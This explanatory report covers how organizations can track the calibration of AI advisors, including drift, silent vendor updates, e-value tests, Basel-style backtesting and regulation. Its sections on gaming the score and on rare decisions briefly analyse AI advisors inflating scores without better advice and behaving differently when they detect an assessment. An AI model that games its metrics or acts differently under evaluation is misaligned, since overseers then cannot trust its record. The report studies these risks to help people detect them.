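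How much to adjust depends on how many records there are. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, researchers predicted a heart complication of the childhood illness Kawasaki disease. The complication occurred in 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou, and the researchers changed only the level of the predictions. Two models in *Validation of Risk Prediction Models to Inform Clinical Decisions* overstated the risks of patients with kidney injury until researchers adjusted both the level and the spread of the predictions. Rebuilding a model entirely is riskier because, as *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* notes, a model that learns only from a small amount of new data may fit chance patterns in that data.

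Recalibration helps while the advisor's errors stay the same, but if they change, it can correct for an error that no longer exists. Suppose claims at 90% used to be true 75% of the time, so the department's software changes 90% to 75%. Then the vendor releases a version whose 90% claims are true 90% of the time. The software still shows buyers 75%, which is now 15 points too low. A rule learned during a year of shortages can cause the same problem once supplies return to normal. The log should therefore keep the advisor's original probability next to the corrected one, so that the department can test and refit the rule.

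### Drift in clinical prediction models

The best long-term evidence on such changes comes from medicine, where researchers have followed fixed statistical models for a decade or more. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. The study covered 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011.

| | Average predicted risk | Patients who died |
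|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% |

Predicted risk rose partly because patients were older, while actual deaths fell. The model went from overpredicting deaths by about a third to overpredicting them almost threefold. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that tracked only discrimination would have missed the worsening calibration.

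Models of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals behaved similarly. Researchers built them on admissions from 2003 and tested them on later patients up to 2012. The AUROC stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overstated the risk as the rate of injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compares seven types of model and reports that neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees) drifted less than regressions. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) advise updating models when drift speeds up, not only once or twice a year.

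In a Polish study, *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) examined what kind of correction such drift requires. They distinguish level drift, which a change in the baseline risk can correct, from structural drift, in which the individual risk factors need new weights. They divided 25,344 intensive care admissions between 2010 and 2020 into five consecutive periods, fitted a model on the earlier periods and tested it on the next.

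In the last period the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die, and 40.5% did. The spread of its predictions was still about right, since the best exponent to apply to its odds was between 0.99 and 1.19 across the four tests. The drift was therefore mostly in the overall level of predicted risk, and multiplying all the odds by about 0.82 would have corrected it.

This is surprising, because the link between individual risk factors and death changed over time for 22 of 48 factors, although only six of these changes remained after the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients and hospitals. High blood pressure went from a sign of lower risk to a sign of higher risk as its recorded frequency rose from 37.5% to 61.1%. Liberski and colleagues think the model held up because these changes partly canceled out. The number of participating units also fell from 29 to 15, so the study can't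 fully separate changes in patients from changes in which units reported them.

Moving a model to another place can matter as much as the passage of ten years. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of a covid-19 model on patients from 24 groups in 16 countries. On average, 65% as many patients died as the model predicted, but in a new group the figure could be expected to fall anywhere from 23% to 189%. Another model seemed to recognize hip fractures in X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients matched on health and on factors such as the scanner used, its AUROC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. A purchasing advisor that had learned to rely on a supplier's email template could fail in the same way when the supplier changes the template.

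None of these models changed during the studies. An AI advisor's cases can change in all the same ways, and its vendor can also replace the advisor.

### When the vendor changes the model

Vendors don't always announce a change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 language-model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. The researchers found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly available weights, which users might expect to be stable. When the researchers asked two providers about the changes, both declined to give details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

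For services that don't reveal these probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) finds prompts to which even a slightly altered model gives noticeably different answers, then repeats them and compares the replies. This costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that used only a model's answers. A department can use either check to decide when to start a new record, but neither shows whether calibration has improved or worsened.

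Documentation may not show whether the advisor has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one customers are using. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers treat an update like any other change to their software and block it until it passes their own tests.

Those tests need to compare both versions on the same questions. Suppose the old version scored 0.12 last year, when 20% of orders were late, and the new version scores 0.09 this year, when 10% are late. An advisor that said 10% every time would also score 0.09 this year. On this year's orders, the old version would have scored 0.083 with its probabilities unchanged, and 0.074 with the base-rate correction. So although the score improved, the department has replaced a useful advisor with one whose forecasts may not distinguish between suppliers at all.

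To avoid this, the organization can run both versions on every new order for a few weeks before switching. It can retire the old version before the outcomes arrive, because the log already holds that version's probabilities.

The department should also avoid changing the prompt on the same day as the model. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, considers changing both at once the riskiest case and recommends testing each change separately before testing them together. For example, a prompt that tells the advisor to be bolder might improve a cautious old model but make its successor overconfident. Testing all four combinations of model and prompt would reveal this. The department should test the effect of new documents, such as a supplier's production schedule, in the same way.

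### Checking the record every week

A department that expects sudden changes will want to check calibration often, but ordinary statistical tests aren't designed for repeated checks. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the department runs it once, on a number of claims fixed beforehand. If it repeats the test on the growing record as equal batches of claims come in, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five checks, 25% after 20 and 32% after 50. A manager who checks every week and stops at the first bad result has roughly a one-in-three chance of wrongly concluding, within a year, that a perfectly calibrated advisor is miscalibrated.

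E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the advisor is calibrated. It is like the payout from a $1 bet against the advisor, at odds that are fair if the advisor's probabilities are right. Someone who keeps reinvesting the winnings can't expect to profit if the advisor is calibrated, so a large profit is evidence that the advisor is miscalibrated.

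Suppose the advisor states 90% for a series of claims, and the department suspects that only 75% are true. Each claim multiplies the evidence by the probability of its outcome under the suspicion, divided by its probability under the advisor's figure:

$$\text{true: }\frac{0.75}{0.90}\approx0.83,\qquad \text{false: }\frac{0.25}{0.10}=2.5.$$

If the advisor is right, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1. A result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the product $e_t$ after $t$ claims rarely becomes large, however often anyone looks:

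$$P\left(e_t\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}\text{ for some }t\right)\le\alpha.$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 20. Four misses in a row are enough, since $2.5^4$ is about 39. Eight misses in 31 claims are also enough, since they bring the evidence to about 23.

If 75% is the true rate, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

$$0.75\ln0.833+0.25\ln2.5\approx0.092$$

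per claim. Since $\ln20$ is about 3.0, the alarm takes roughly 32 claims, although luck can make it much earlier or later.

The test works well only if the suspected rate is close to the true one. If 85% of the claims are true, the evidence against the advisor tends to shrink even though the advisor is overconfident. The department can hedge by betting half its dollar on 75% and half on 85%, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. The alarm then takes about 40 claims if the true rate is 75%, and about 300 if it is 85%, because smaller errors are harder to detect. The department could also use past claims to choose the next bet, as long as it fixes each bet before it learns the outcome.

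A long good record makes a later change slower to detect. After 100 calibrated claims, the evidence would typically have fallen to about 0.0007. If the advisor then became overconfident, the alarm would take around 111 claims to go off instead of 32. To shorten the delay, the department could divide its dollar into 12 parts at the start of the year and begin a new bet with one part each month. A bet that starts just as the advisor changes would need about 59 claims.

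### What continuous tests have found

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops such tests for forecasts of quantities like wind speed. If these forecasts are calibrated, outcomes fall equally often in each tenth of the predicted distribution. In simulations with 360 forecasts, tests based on e-values detected errors about as well as ordinary tests if they could stop early, but less well if they used only the final e-value.

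They then applied the tests to forecasts for 22 German weather stations from 2009 to early 2014. For one-day-ahead wind forecasts in Schwerin, the outcomes over the full period were spread almost evenly, so the forecasts looked calibrated. But by the end of 2011 the e-value had passed 10 million. The forecasts had been biased in one direction until then and in the other afterward, so the errors canceled out over the full period. On Helgoland, the evidence against the temperature forecasts grew in the first half of each year but not in the second, which revealed a seasonal fault.

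Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, found similar cases in economics. They replayed past inflation forecasts as if they were arriving month by month. One model for the euro area passed an ordinary test on the full period, with a p-value of 0.815. Its e-value stayed near 1 for years, then began rising in late 2022 and reached about 10 million, because the model had been far too certain during the surge in inflation.

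A falling e-value doesn't mean that calibration has recovered. The same type of model for the United States gave forecasts that were too uncertain in the 1990s, and the evidence against it rose to about 10,000. In the early 2000s its forecasts became too certain, but the evidence fell because the test was still tuned to the old error. An ordinary test sometimes does better. One rejected another euro-area model with a p-value of 0.004, while that model's e-value briefly reached 100 and then was below 1 for most of the period. The department should therefore plot recent claims separately as well as watch the e-value.

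### Claims about overlapping periods

Multiplying the evidence works only if each outcome is known before the advisor makes the next claim in the series. Suppose that every Monday the advisor gives a 90% chance that a foundry will make no late delivery in the next four weeks. A single late delivery can make four consecutive claims false, which multiplies the evidence by 39 and sets off the alarm. If four such claims were always all true or all false, the product of their evidence factors would average 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 39 = 4.3 for a calibrated advisor, far above the limit of 1.

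Arnold and colleagues split the claims into separate series. With four-week periods there are four, each containing every fourth claim, so that periods within a series don't overlap. The department multiplies within each series and averages the four results:

$$\text{combined evidence}=\frac{M_1+M_2+\dots+M_h}{h}$$

Here $h$ is the number of series, and each of $M_1$ to $M_h$ is the product of the factors from the settled claims in one series. If all four series start at 1, the late delivery now raises the average to 2.5, not 39.

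The average is a valid e-value at any date fixed in advance, but someone who keeps watching it can still stop at a misleading moment, when some claims are open and their likely outcomes are already visible. Arnold and colleagues offer two solutions. A department that decides to stop can wait for the next $h-1$ outcomes and include them, whatever they are. Or it can track the highest value each series has reached and raise an alarm when the average of these highs reaches $20\,e\ln h$, where $e$ is Euler's number, 2.718. For four series, that raises the threshold from 20 to 75.

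This delays the alarm. With the higher threshold and a true rate of 75%, each series would need about 47 claims, or nearly 190 Mondays in total. Grob and colleagues, who use the same split, had at most 175 monthly forecasts for the euro area. For forecasts 12 months ahead, that leaves fewer than 15 in each of the 12 series. At that range, their e-values did not reject a simple forecast based on recent average inflation, while the ordinary test did, with a p-value of 0.01. The e-values still rejected several other models because the surge in inflation was so large. A department would do better to add claims about other foundries, or about shorter periods, than to wait more than three years.

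Watching many records at once also brings back false alarms. With ten independent topics and a threshold of 20 for each, the chance that at least one calibrated record sets off an alarm can reach 40%. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) discusses this problem for wind forecasts tested in several ways at once. The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold to 200 for each topic, which keeps the total risk at 5%.

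### Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm shows that outcomes no longer match the stated probabilities, but not why. The quickest check is to rerun a fixed set of old questions with the documents saved in the log. If the answers have shifted by more than they normally vary from run to run, the advisor has changed. If they haven't, the department can compare this quarter's mix of suppliers and products with last quarter's, and look at each kind of order separately. The alarm may have gone off only because the department now buys more castings, which the advisor has always been wrong about.

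If the advisor's probabilities are off in the same direction for every kind of order, and multiplying the odds by a single factor corrects them all, the base rate has probably changed. If the error is confined to orders from one foundry, no general correction will help. That foundry's emails may no longer mean what they used to, and a buyer should call the foundry.

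## Who should keep the score, and how do people and AI systems respond to it?

Someone has to determine whether the advisor's claims were correct, calculate the scores and decide how to respond to an alarm. In a purchasing department, the manager who chose the advisor is the obvious candidate because they know the suppliers, but a poor score would reflect badly on their choice.

### Insiders and outsiders

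Even honest people can produce a biased record when some outcomes are unclear. Suppose the advisor gave 100 claims an 80% chance of being true, and 70 clearly proved true, 20 proved false, and ten remained ambiguous. A manager who gives the advisor the benefit of the doubt counts all ten as true, and the advisor looks perfectly calibrated. A buyer who resents the advisor counts them as false, and it looks ten points overconfident. The vendor has the strongest reason to be generous, since the score may decide whether the department renews the contract.

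The argument for letting insiders settle claims is that outsiders often don't know what happened. A buyer may know that an order came late because the department itself changed the drawing, which voids the claim, but an auditor who sees only the scanner record would count the order as late. Outsiders would have had similar trouble at Open Philanthropy, where staff usually settled their own predictions.

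Automatic records don't remove the need for people who know the work. A dock scanner can record that castings arrived on time, but not that they were cracked. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the companies that build and use AI systems hold most of the data on failures, but that some failures come to light only when affected people report them. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

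A department can have buyers supply the evidence and someone outside purchasing apply the settlement rule without seeing the stated probabilities. A person who doesn't know whether the advisor gave an order 20% or 80% can't easily tell which verdict would improve the advisor's score. Someone else then settles a random 50 claims again, which takes about 11 hours at the pace of Bosse and colleagues' expert.

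The direction of the disagreements matters as well as their number. If the two people disagree on five of the 50 claims, and mistakes are equally likely to go either way, the chance that all five original verdicts favored the advisor is only about 3%.

### The Basel backtest

Banks have worked under such a split for years. The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, lets banks use their own models to calculate the capital they need against trading losses. Each day the model produces a value-at-risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The Committee's *Internal models approach* defines a day with a larger loss as an exception. The bank does the calculations, but the Committee sets the rule for counting exceptions and the consequences of having them.

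An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, about a year. The table shows the three zones, with error rates from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The last column is for a model whose value-at-risk is exceeded by losses on 2% of days, twice the intended rate.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Chance for an accurate model | Chance for a model with twice the exceptions |
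|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% |

The Committee uses three zones because no single cutoff works well. Rejecting every model with five or more exceptions would exclude 11% of accurate models and still accept 44% of inaccurate ones. In the amber zone, the supervisor generally raises the capital requirement and asks the bank for more information. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically and may ban the model.

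The increases are meant to make up for the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days. If losses followed a normal distribution, restoring 99% coverage would take an increase of about 13%, roughly the step from 1.50 to 1.70.

A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its result by losing records. The bank must also count exceptions twice, once using its actual profit or loss and once using the profit or loss it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions, and report the higher count. The second count excludes the effect of the day's trading. Banks can calculate it because they can look up market prices for positions they no longer hold, but a purchasing department has no way to look up when an order would have arrived if the buyer hadn't visited the supplier.

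The department can still use the zones. Amber starts at the lowest number of misses where an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of missing that many or fewer, and red starts where that chance reaches 99.99%. For 100 claims stated at 90%, amber would start at 15 misses and red at 23. An advisor whose 90% claims come true only 75% of the time would be in the red zone about seven times in ten and in amber nearly all the other times. These figures assume independent claims and a single check at the end.

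The Basel Committee based its original framework on tests that many banks already ran for themselves. Organizations that use AI advisors have no such common practice yet.

### Rules for AI systems

US guidance on bank models is less specific. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) in April 2026. It describes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what happened, and ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the model still works as products, clients and markets change. Both practices also apply to models a bank buys from a vendor.

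The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. But it says the quality of a review depends on its rigor, not on how the organization is structured, so independence alone is not enough.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standard, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, the kinds an organization would most likely use as an advisor today. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that the regulators would ask for information about banks' use of such systems. The OCC (2026) has since published a framework, called "Super Intelligence", to help its examiners assess them. The framework bases the strength of controls on the harm a failure could cause, not on how advanced the technology is. A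 simple program that can make payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

The European Union places the legal duty to monitor AI systems mainly on their sellers. Article 72 of its AI Act, in the chapter *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, though it doesn't mention calibration. The organizations that use the systems may supply some of the data.

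The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also replaced a planned mandatory template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027.

The monitoring duty is in a different chapter, and the postponement doesn't mention it. The Digital Policy Alert tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the duty as having applied to AI in some regulated products since August 2, 2026. If that reading is right, providers of that AI must already monitor compliance with requirements that don't apply yet.

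An advisor that predicts deliveries is unlikely to count as high-risk, so a purchasing department will probably have to write its own rules.

### Gaming the score

Once a score affects contracts or bonuses, people have a reason to improve the score without improving the advice. Forethought's proposed reliability tracker would create the same incentive. A model that a vendor trains on the score can also learn to raise it without giving better advice, even if no one intends that.

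A vendor can improve an advisor's average Brier score by setting it up to add easy claims. If the advisor scores 0.20 on 100 difficult claims, adding 300 near-certain ones lowers its average to about 0.05. Comparing the advisor with a baseline removes this advantage if the baseline also gets the easy claims right. With a baseline that scores 0.25 on the difficult claims, the advisor's skill is 20% with or without the padding. The department then has to maintain a baseline that accounts for easy claims. Last year's late-delivery rate, for example, doesn't account for goods that are already on the truck. Fixed templates also prevent padding, but they leave out unexpected warnings, such as news of a strike, which may be the most valuable advice.

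An advisor can avoid ever being wrong by making vague claims such as "delays are possible." When the department can't settle a claim, it should count the claim as a miss only if the wording made it impossible to settle. The Basel rule would count every unsettled claim as a miss, which is fair to a bank because the bank controls both the model and the data. But suppose 81 of 90 settled claims made with 90% confidence proved true, and a scanner failure wiped out the outcomes of ten more. Counting those ten as misses would lower the success rate from 90% to 81%, even though the AI vendor doesn't control the scanner. Penalizing only unclear wording still requires someone to judge the wording, and advisors will tend to favor claims that are easy to measure over claims that matter.

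**Abstention.** Suppose 20 of 100 orders arrive late. The advisor gives a 5% chance of lateness to 40 orders, all of which arrive on time, and says it lacks information about the rest. Its score on the orders it answered is an excellent 0.0025. If the department scores each abstention as a forecast of the 20% base rate, the overall score becomes 0.145, only slightly better than the 0.16 for forecasting 20% on every order. But this rule can lead an advisor to guess when telling the buyer that the files contain nothing relevant would be more useful.

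**Prizes for the best score.** A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants a good average score. Suppose ten vendors compete for a contract that goes to the best score, and all believe a claim has a 70% chance of being true. If they all report 70%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning a random draw. If one reports 100% while the others report 70%, it has a 70% chance of winning outright, even though exaggerating worsens its expected Brier score. Adding more claims doesn't solve the problem, because a vendor can exaggerate on one and answer the others honestly.

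Paying each forecaster by its own score removes this incentive. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024), a participant's score on one randomly chosen question set the chance of winning $5, so nobody could gain by beating the others. The disadvantage for a department is that it pays for forecasts that contain little information. A bonus of $1,000 multiplied by one minus the Brier score would pay $880 to an advisor that scores 0.12, but also $840 to one that always gives the 20% base rate. Paying only for improvement over the base rate is cheaper, but if the bonus can't go below zero, a vendor that is behind can gamble without risking any money.

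**Training on the scorecard.** A vendor that gets the department's log can use it to improve the model, which is often good. But the department can then no longer test the model on the old claims, because the model has learned their outcomes. The model may also learn the habits of whoever judged those claims. If an AI judge overlooks surcharges in the small print, a model trained on its verdicts could learn to overlook them too, and its score would rise.

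The department can limit its scoring of the new version to later claims. It can also keep a random share of settlements secret from the vendor and have a person check them. If it withholds 200 of 1,000 claims and finds an 80% success rate, that estimate has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. But withholding claims leaves the vendor with fewer examples for correcting real mistakes. The EU's approach makes this trade-off harder to avoid because providers need users' data to monitor their systems.

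An advisor that places orders can also improve its score by choosing suppliers whose deliveries are easy to predict, even if they are expensive. Having buyers choose the suppliers prevents this, but automation then saves the department less time.

### Why routine success says little about rare decisions

A calibration score applies only to the kinds of claims used to calculate it, even if nobody has gamed it. Suppose an advisor has made 1,000 well-calibrated delivery forecasts, and a board asks it whether to buy a competitor. Delivery forecasts depend on shipping notices and past delays, while the success of an acquisition may depend on whether two groups of engineers can work together.

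A few past acquisitions don't help much. If the advisor gave three of them an 80% chance of success each, the probability that all three would succeed was 51% if the advisor was right and 12.5% if the true chance was 50% each. Three successes therefore favor the advisor by about four to one, which is weak support for spending $50 million. Partial pooling doesn't help either, because the differences between castings and cable reveal little about how much an acquisition differs from both.

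The Basel test has a similar limit. It counts how often losses exceed the model's value-at-risk figure but doesn't measure by how much. A bank with four such losses stays in the green zone whether they were slightly above that figure or 20 times as large. The test also covers only one-day losses. The capital rules concern longer periods, but a bank's positions change too much over several days for a fair comparison.

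A harder problem arises if a system behaves differently when being assessed. This can happen without deception. A vendor might run a more expensive version during a trial, or the word "evaluation" in a prompt might lead a model to check its work more carefully. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

If a system could always recognize an assessment, a good record would be just as likely whether or not its behavior changed afterward. By Bayes' rule,

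$$\frac{P(\text{changes}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{consistent}\mid\text{record})}=\frac{P(\text{changes})}{P(\text{consistent})}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{changes})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{consistent})}}_{=\,1}.$$

The record would then provide no evidence on the question, however long it was. Suppose instead that the system mistakes 10% of assessed claims for ordinary ones, and that it is wrong about 30% of the claims it takes to be ordinary and 10% of the claims it knows are being assessed. Its error rate in the record would be 12%, compared with 10% if it recognized every assessed claim. The department would need about 1,850 claims to detect that difference using a statistical test with the usual error rates.

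Scoring real work is a better defense. If the log covers every order, the advisor has no unassessed orders on which to behave differently. If people can check only a sample, software should choose the sample after the advisor has answered. But neither method prevents the advisor from treating a question about a $50 million acquisition differently from one about a delivery. For decisions like the acquisition, the board needs other evidence, such as an independent analysis or a test of the assumptions behind the advice.

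### Do people use the information well?

A good scorecard helps only if it improves decisions. Caplin and colleagues tested how well people use advice from a calibrated AI system. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. About two thirds of participants also saw an AI system's estimate for half the photographs. The researchers told these participants that the AI was calibrated and was better than the average person but worse than the best.

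With the AI's help, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.4%, but 68% of the people who had this help would have done better by simply following the AI. They repeated its estimate, to within a percentage point, only 6% of the time. The AI was about as good as the top 6% of people working alone, so "better than average" understated its skill. A scorecard would have given them a more exact description, but the experiment can't show whether they would have used it.

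Working alone, about 80% of the participants were overconfident, and on average their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. Among equally able people, those with a more accurate view of their own ability gained more from the AI. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. More confident people lost more than others when the AI was right and less than others when it was wrong.

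A scorecard for the advisor therefore covers only half of what a buyer needs to know. The department could also ask buyers for their own probability before they see the advisor's, then score that estimate, the advisor's and the buyer's final one. If the final estimates are worse than the advisor's, buyers are overriding it too often or in the wrong cases. To save time, the department might do this only for a random sample of orders. Caplin and colleagues cite several studies in which training improved people's calibration, some with sessions of less than an hour.

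Guessing ages is very different from buying castings, since a buyer may know things about a supplier that the advisor doesn't, while the participants saw the same photographs as the AI. But expertise doesn't guarantee good use of advice. Caplin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which the AI was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, yet its help didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists used the AI's predictions but combined them incorrectly with their own judgment.

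Neither experiment tested a scorecard. Caplin and colleagues' participants took about 25 minutes on average and weren't told during the task whether they or the AI had been right, so they couldn't learn from a track record. No published study seems to have followed an organization that kept a scorecard on an AI advisor for years and measured whether the organization's decisions improved. The closest evidence is about people scoring themselves, and people at Open Philanthropy who had personal calibration charts showed no visible gain in accuracy.

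A large purchasing department could run such a test by showing the scorecard to a random half of its buyers, giving all the buyers the same advice, and comparing what their decisions cost, including express freight, supplier visits and lost production. If costs typically vary by $4,000 from order to order, detecting a saving of $500 an order would take about 1,000 orders in each group. It would take more if some buyers are consistently better than others.
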